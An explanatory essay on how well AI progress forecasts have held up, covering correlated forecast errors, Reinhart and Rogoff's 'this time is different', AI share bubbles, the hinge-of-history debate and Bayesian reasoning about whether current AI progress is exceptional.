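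### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that its quantitative metrics had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% after more data came in. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it predicted $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion.

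Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that time horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. They did not, and he concluded that progress that year was only somewhat faster than before.

Predictions about jobs have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

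Forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and how fast AI revenue would grow. They were more accurate about the wider economy, where most of them expected little effect. This pattern is consistent with AI's abilities growing faster than firms can reorganise to use them. Because the errors differed by subject, no single correction would improve every AI forecast.

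### Why ten misses can be worth two

A forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction should adjust the next forecast, but by less than the average miss if the questions are related. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the superforecasters' probabilities on four AI questions would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur if the questions were independent. But one cause, such as better training methods, could produce all four. If the Olympiad result could happen only if the other three did too, the chance of all four is 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the AI specialists, the chance is 1 in 500 if the questions were independent and 1 in 12 if they were related in this way. The forecasts look poor either way, but much less so if the questions were related.

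Statisticians can express this as an effective number of questions. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then n errors carry about as much information as

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ten forecasts were 5 points too low on average. Some of this may be a lasting bias and some may be chance. If chance errors have twice the variance that the forecaster expects of a lasting bias, the best correction to the next forecast is 5 × m/(m + 2) points.

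| Correlation between errors | Ten misses are worth | Correction to the next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.2 points |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 points |

If forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, a thousand questions would provide less evidence than two independent ones. The correlation is probably high for AI tests, since models that do well on one tend to do well on others, and a single strong release can beat the forecasts for all of them. The errors aren't perfectly correlated, because the 2025 forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

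Misses from different years are more informative, and the record across years is mixed. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the experts' overall forecasts "just right". Forecasts from 2022 were too slow, those for 2025 were too slow in some cases and too fast in others, and those for 2026 have mostly been too slow again. Expert opinion has shifted with these results. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experts lengthening their timelines during 2025, then shortening them within months.

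A correction also goes out of date once forecasters make it themselves. Todd says he had fixed his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. Adding several points to his later forecasts would therefore correct the same error twice.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

Most of these forecasts are about levels, such as a test score on a given date. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), in which eight people with experience in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters answered questions directly about acceleration.

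They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years, it grew a millionfold in total. Matching that in two years, a threefold acceleration, would require thousandfold growth each year.

The question compares two models by how much more computation developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older one's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. Because no single test covers such a wide range of ability, two models count as equally good if a hypothetical panel of experts would judge their economic value to be equal. Nobody has convened such a panel, so it may be hard to tell whose forecasts were right.

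| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' estimate would more than double if they learned that AI could do month-long research projects, but the experts' estimate would stay almost unchanged. Neither group would learn much from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027.

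The groups agreed much less about consequences. They considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. These medians could easily have been different, because there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

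The question is still open. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled doesn't settle it, because that estimate covers one company, uses a different metric and has a later baseline. The pilot's baseline ends just before the 2024 speed-up, so a threefold acceleration is easier to reach from it than from METR's. But little time remains, since the last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027.

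### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

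A much larger revision came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

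METR's comparison with the earlier rate suggests that progress is unusually fast, while the 4% shows only that the model gave it a low probability. Measurement error may also explain some of the surprise, since METR would not have been shocked by an overall acceleration by a factor of 1.3 instead of about 2. If AI caused 80% of that smaller speed-up, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24.

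The revised forecast uses several methods, with central dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods are not independent, because one extrapolates from Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, another extrapolates from Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does, and the earliest date depends on METR's study of Anthropic. If progress at Anthropic is slower than reported, most of the dates would move later.

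That earliest date comes from running the August model many times and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. In a typical run that was kept, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. If real AI systems had worse judgement than that, the runs match the observed speed-up for the wrong reason, and the dates they give for later events are unreliable. The forecast also moves later if the runs must match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May as well. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but could not firmly conclude what it was.

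## Arguments about whether the present can be exceptional

Many people would dismiss the AI Futures Project's forecast without looking at its model, because in every boom someone claims that the old rules no longer apply. Others doubt such forecasts because history may continue for millions of years, which makes it unlikely that the decisive moment falls within our lifetimes. Neither objection depends on data about AI, and both can be argued carefully.

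### What Reinhart and Rogoff found

*This Time Is Different* (Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, 2009) collects records of government defaults, banking panics, inflation and currency crashes in 66 countries over eight centuries. Before many of these crises, people believed their own boom was safe. Reinhart and Rogoff call this belief a syndrome and sum it up as "crises do not happen to us, here and now". Believers usually credit better policy, lessons from past mistakes or new technology. The table shows five examples.

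| Crisis | Why people thought this time was different |
|---|---|
| Emerging-market defaults, 1930s | No more world wars, lasting growth, low debts |
| Developing-country debt, 1980s | High commodity prices, low interest rates, loans from banks instead of bondholders |
| Asia, 1990s | Cautious budgets, high savings, no remembered crises |
| Latin America, 1990s and early 2000s | Loans from bondholders instead of banks |
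| United States, late 2000s | Globalisation, the technology boom, better monetary policy, new kinds of debt |

Some of these reasons contradict each other. Before the 1980s crisis, lenders felt safe because large banks had made the loans and would watch the borrowers closely. In the 1990s they felt safe because the loans came from so many bondholders that a government would find it very hard to renegotiate. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council as *This Time Is Different* (2009), Rogoff recalled hearing at the International Monetary Fund that Argentina was safe because it had tied its currency to the dollar, and that Brazil was safe because it had not. An argument that AI is different deserves the same suspicion if the person making it would draw the same conclusion from the opposite facts.

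Other developments seemed new only because records of earlier cases were missing. *This Time is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008) gives the example of governments borrowing at home, which people wrongly believed was new. Rogoff said the historical figures were so hard to find that even the International Monetary Fund didn't have them.

Financial crises recur because governments, banks or households keep building up debt, often short-term debt that they must keep renewing, until lenders lose confidence and refuse to renew it. This could happen to any AI company that borrows heavily to build data centres, however good its models are. But the same mechanism doesn't apply to the models' abilities, because published algorithms remain available after lenders withdraw. The history of financial crises is therefore useful evidence about how AI investment might end, but much weaker evidence about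 how fast AI is improving.

Even in finance, "this time is different" is sometimes true. Reinhart and Rogoff found that countries eventually stop defaulting on their debts. France defaulted about every 30 years until around 1800, and someone who predicted then that the pattern would end would have been right. Rich countries don't outgrow banking crises, however, so the same prediction about those would have been wrong. The five examples in the table are all booms that ended badly, so they don't show how often "this time is different" is a mistake. To learn that, we would also need to count the booms in which people said it and no crisis followed.

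### Overpriced shares and unusual progress

AI shares could soar or crash whether AI is improving at an ordinary pace or at record speed. Rogoff warned investors about the AI rally in Oliver Wyman Forum's *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally*, saying, "Don't confuse the market with growth."

*The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) explains how share prices can fall even if a technology succeeds and investors are rational. While only a few firms depend on a new technology, investors can protect themselves against its failure by also owning shares in other firms. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return for the risk, which lowers share prices.

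Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 per share every year and require a 5% return, which makes the share worth $200. The technology then succeeds and they expect $12 a year, but they now require an 8% return. The share is now worth $150, a quarter less than before, although expected profits are a fifth higher.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* finds that 73% of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 had share-price bubbles. More radical innovations had larger bubbles, and on average the companies' shares still did unusually well from the start of the bubble to its end. A bubble in AI shares would therefore not show that AI was unimportant. It wouldn't show that AI was important either, because the sample contains only major innovations, and failed ones may have had bubbles just as often.

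In 2026, analysts disagreed about whether the bubble had burst. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics thought it arguably had, judging by valuations. In August, Andersson and colleagues found that US share prices, relative to the previous ten years' earnings, were close to their historical peak. CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported in September that some Wall Street analysts thought the AI boom in shares was ending. Meanwhile, AI models set several new ECI records.

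### The hinge-of-history argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." Some people who agree think the risk of human extinction is unusually high now. Others expect that whoever controls the first superintelligent AI could permanently set civilisation's values.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, argues that the claim is probably false. He measures a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now, as opposed to investing them for later. He then asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. His main argument goes like this:

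1. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people are still to come. MacAskill's lowest figure is 100 trillion.
2. Before looking at any evidence, people should assume that they are equally likely to be anyone in this population. Their chance of being among the million most influential is then 1 in 100 million.
3. To raise that chance to 1 in 10, they would need evidence about 10 million times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.
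4. The available evidence consists mainly of informal arguments about future events, which cannot be nearly that strong.
5. So people alive today are probably not among the most influential ever.

The ratio in the third step is called a Bayes factor. For comparison, a medical trial that barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive.

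MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards and every suit comes out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

His second argument is based on past trends. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and accepted slavery as natural. People today can do more good with the same resources because they know more about science and morality. Later generations should know more still, so they should have more influence than we do.

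### Replies to MacAskill

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives.

Allowing for extinction greatly raises the starting chance. Suppose the total population is equally likely to be 1 million or 99 million. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then just over 50%, because everyone is in that group if the population is only 1 million. Dividing 1 million by the average population of 50 million would wrongly give 1 in 50. Mogensen considers a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. This alone makes the starting chance at least 1 in 77,000, more than a thousand times MacAskill's 1 in 100 million.

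Mogensen also finds a conflict between MacAskill's two arguments. If influence has always risen, people today are the most influential so far. But at least 100 billion people have already lived, so by MacAskill's method a person's prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is 1 in 100,000 or less. MacAskill would need strong evidence for the claim about people today too.

MacAskill's definition of influence is another problem. It excludes the good people do by investing, and he counts time spent recruiting other altruists as investment. Yet he says people in 1600 might have had influence by shaping the values of their era. Mogensen sees no clear principle behind this distinction, and the second argument depends on the distinction.

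In his paper, MacAskill also answers two critics of an earlier version. Toby Ord proposed a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior. MacAskill answers that its results depend heavily on which people are counted, and that it would have placed the most influential people in the past. Greg Lewis pointed out that altruists need to compare the present only with times to which they could pass on resources, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts that this narrower claim is much more plausible, but still thinks today is unlikely to be the best moment in a thousand years.

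MacAskill considers fast economic growth the best argument against his view. If the economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, its output would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at the present rate must therefore be a brief episode in history. This makes the present highly unusual, although the next few centuries could be equally so. MacAskill credits the calculation to Hanson, but Hanson saw nothing special in the AI boom of the 2010s. These views are compatible because the growth argument compares the present with thousands of years, while Hanson was comparing the AI boom with a few decades.

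### "Most important ever" and "faster than the last decade"

People sometimes answer evidence of faster AI progress by saying that every generation thinks it is special, but that objection applies to a much larger claim than the claim that AI progress has sped up. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to raise each claim's probability to 50%.

| Claim | Starting chance | Bayes factor needed for 50% |
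|---|---|---|
| AI progressed faster this decade than last | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| This was AI's fastest decade since 1956 | 1 in 7 | 6 |
| People today are among the million most influential (Mogensen's figure) | 1 in 77,000 | About 77,000 |
| People today are among the million most influential (MacAskill's figure) | 1 in 100 million | About 100 million |

The first two rows treat every decade as equally likely to be the fastest. If progress usually speeds up over time, the latest decade is more likely to be the fastest than those rows imply.

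Evidence for the smaller claims is also easier to get. An analyst can measure how fast the ECI rose before and after 2024, but not the influence of people who will live a million years from now.

### A worked example

A claim between these extremes is that AI has entered an exceptional period, meaning one in which the pace of progress doubles and stays doubled. Suppose that 1 in 20 periods is exceptional, and that a metric bends upwards in 30% of exceptional periods and 5% of ordinary ones. An upward bend then has a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of the period being exceptional.

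Out of 2,000 periods, 100 are exceptional, and 30 of those show a bend. Of the 1,900 ordinary periods, 95 show a bend. A bend therefore appears in 125 periods, 30 of which are exceptional, so an analyst who sees one has a 24% chance of being in an exceptional period.

For any starting probability p and Bayes factor B, the formula is

P = pB / (pB + 1 − p)

The table shows how the answer changes with each input.

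| Starting probability | B = 2 | B = 6 | B = 20 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 6% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 24% | 51% | 84% |
| 1 in 5 | 33% | 60% | 83% | 96% |
| 1 in 2 | 67% | 86% | 95% | 99% |

Two people who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions if they started with different prior probabilities. If the evidence favors the period being exceptional by a Bayes factor of 6, someone whose prior was 1 in 5 should think it probably is exceptional, while someone whose prior was 1 in 20 should think it probably isn't.

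Impressive demonstrations are weak evidence that a boom is exceptional, with a Bayes factor close to 1, because ordinary booms produce them too. If they appear in every exceptional boom and in 95% of ordinary ones, seeing them raises the probability that a boom is exceptional from 5% to only 5.2%.

A probability well below 50% can still justify some preparation. Hanson told AI Impacts that people who think about the future should divide their effort among scenarios roughly in proportion to probability, with some extra for those with extreme consequences. By that rule, a scenario with a 24% chance would get about a quarter of the effort, or somewhat more if its consequences were extreme.

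### Why three metrics may be worth little more than one

A bend in one metric, with a Bayes factor of 6, raises the probability from 5% to 24%. If three independent metrics all bend, their Bayes factors multiply to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, and the probability rises to 92%. But if the three always bend together because they use the same tests, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at 24%.

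Most real cases fall in between. Suppose half of the false bends come from a flaw in the shared tests that bends every metric at once. All the metrics then bend in at least 2.5% of ordinary periods. In exceptional periods they can't all bend more than 30% of the time, because each one bends only 30% of the time. The combined Bayes factor is therefore at most 30/2.5 = 12, and the probability that the period is exceptional can't exceed 39% even with a hundred metrics.

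This matters for the 2024 speed-up, because the three metrics that showed it all concentrate on programming or mathematics. METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic has a similar weakness, because most of the public evidence comes from a single index. Counts of software vulnerabilities and solutions to old mathematical problems are more useful as additional evidence, because a flaw in AI tests can't affect them.

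### Errors that make the present look more special

An analyst who searches through many metrics will usually find one whose trend bends. With 20 independent metrics and a 5% chance of a false bend in each, the chance of finding at least one in an ordinary period is 64%. In an exceptional period it is nearly 100%. Finding at least one bend therefore has a Bayes factor of only about 1.6, which would raise a 5% probability that the period is exceptional to 8%.

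If readers then learn that the other 19 metrics did not bend, the evidence favors an ordinary period. In this example, exactly one bend in 20 metrics is about 55 times as likely in an ordinary period as in an exceptional one.

Commentators who wanted to call Claude Mythos Preview a leap in hacking ability could cite Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and leave out the pooled evaluations that put the model less than a month ahead of trend. METR reduced this problem of selective evidence in its study of discoveries by including flat records such as Stockfish's rating.

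Vivid demonstrations can mislead people about how much work remains. Hanson told AI Impacts that people in the 1960s thought a machine that could solve chess could do anything. Second Thoughts explains that this seemed reasonable because the only known chess players were humans, who could do everything else as well. Programmers then built good chess programs with methods that had little to do with general intelligence. Hanson suggests asking experienced researchers which simplifying assumptions made a demonstrated task easier.

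The same thing happened with self-driving cars, over a longer period. According to Second Thoughts, engineers saw the full size of the driving problem only as they solved the easier parts. Few people, if any, foresaw that pedestrians would confuse the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that a car would drive into a construction site and stop in wet concrete. An estimate of the remaining work based on the successful race in 2007 could not have allowed for such cases.

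People also forget how impressive earlier results once seemed. What the perceptron did in 1958 sounds trivial now, but at the time it made conscious machines seem close. Comparing how AlphaGo and the perceptron look today therefore makes AlphaGo seem more exceptional than it was. A fairer comparison would use people's reactions to each system when it was new.

MacAskill gives a much older example of overrating the present. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did conquer them, so Li Si was right that it was unusual, but he could not compare it with later ages.

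### Errors that make the present look more ordinary

A success often seems less important once someone has achieved it. In 2023, Second Thoughts noted that five years earlier almost anyone would have said that a top mark in the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for US school students, required substantial reasoning. After GPT-4 did well on the exam, Second Thoughts concluded that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were enough.

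Second Thoughts defends this kind of revision by arguing that we often can't see what a goal leaves out until somebody reaches it. That is a good reason to change one's view of what the exam measures, but not to leave the result out of the record of progress. Someone who discounts every success in this way could never discover that progress had sped up. One can avoid this problem by setting the criterion beforehand, as Hanson did in his bet about revenue from products like GPT-3.

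Some people demand evidence that can only arrive after the change has happened. For example, a count of Millennium Prizes will lag years behind the mathematical proofs, and Hanson's test based on job losses could take decades to come out positive.

In late 2007, while the stock market was still doing well, Reinhart and Rogoff compared US house prices, credit and foreign borrowing with the run-up to earlier financial crises and found the same pattern. If they had waited for proof that a severe crisis was coming, the crisis would have begun before they had it.

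But waiting is sometimes the right policy. Hanson gives the example of car crashes, which are small and frequent enough for engineers to learn from them. He accepts that this approach would fail if AI arrived suddenly and fully formed, but thinks people overestimate how likely that is.

Past rates of progress can also mislead when the causes of progress change. In 2023, Second Thoughts expected human-level AI to take decades, and doubted that the language models of the time could learn to do long, open-ended work just by being made larger. Reasoning training arrived the next year, and by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person a week. Second Thoughts may have been right about the limits of size alone, but later progress came partly from reasoning training.

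Hanson's survey of researchers was a poor guide to progress in language for much the same reason, and France's record of defaults would have misled a forecaster in the 1800s. To avoid this error, forecasters can ask what caused the old rate and whether that cause still operates. But they shouldn't assume that the cause has changed whenever the old rate implies an unwelcome forecast, because that is how people convinced themselves of the beliefs that Reinhart and Rogoff collected.

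### False alarms

Hanson worries that premature warnings about AI will make people ignore a justified one. Some people have been saying for at least 70 years that the robots are about to arrive. Hanson compares such warnings with calls to colonise space. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts have insisted for 50 years that the time has come, and that the public has learned to disregard them. If colonisation does become practical, people may therefore wait too long.

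He distinguishes between saying that a pipe in a nuclear plant could break and saying that it will. An engineer who says it will break loses credibility if it doesn't. But audiences may not notice the difference. Suppose a researcher correctly puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10% a year. There is a 59% chance that five years will pass without one, and critics could count five false alarms even though every estimate was right.

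According to Hanson, computer security experts can give cautious warnings because no crowd of enthusiasts exaggerates them, though companies often ignore the advice anyway. For AI, he imagined 100 experts and 100,000 fans. The fans help attract money and attention, but the experts can't control what the fans say.

If enthusiasts claim every year that the present is exceptional, whatever happens, the claim has a Bayes factor of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether or not the period is exceptional. A listener who thought there was a 1 in 20 chance of an exceptional period should still think so after hearing it. A listener tired of hearing the claim may mistakenly treat it as evidence against an exceptional period and lower the estimate. Listeners should change their estimate only if they see evidence that would look different in an exceptional period, such as a measured change in the rate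 of progress.
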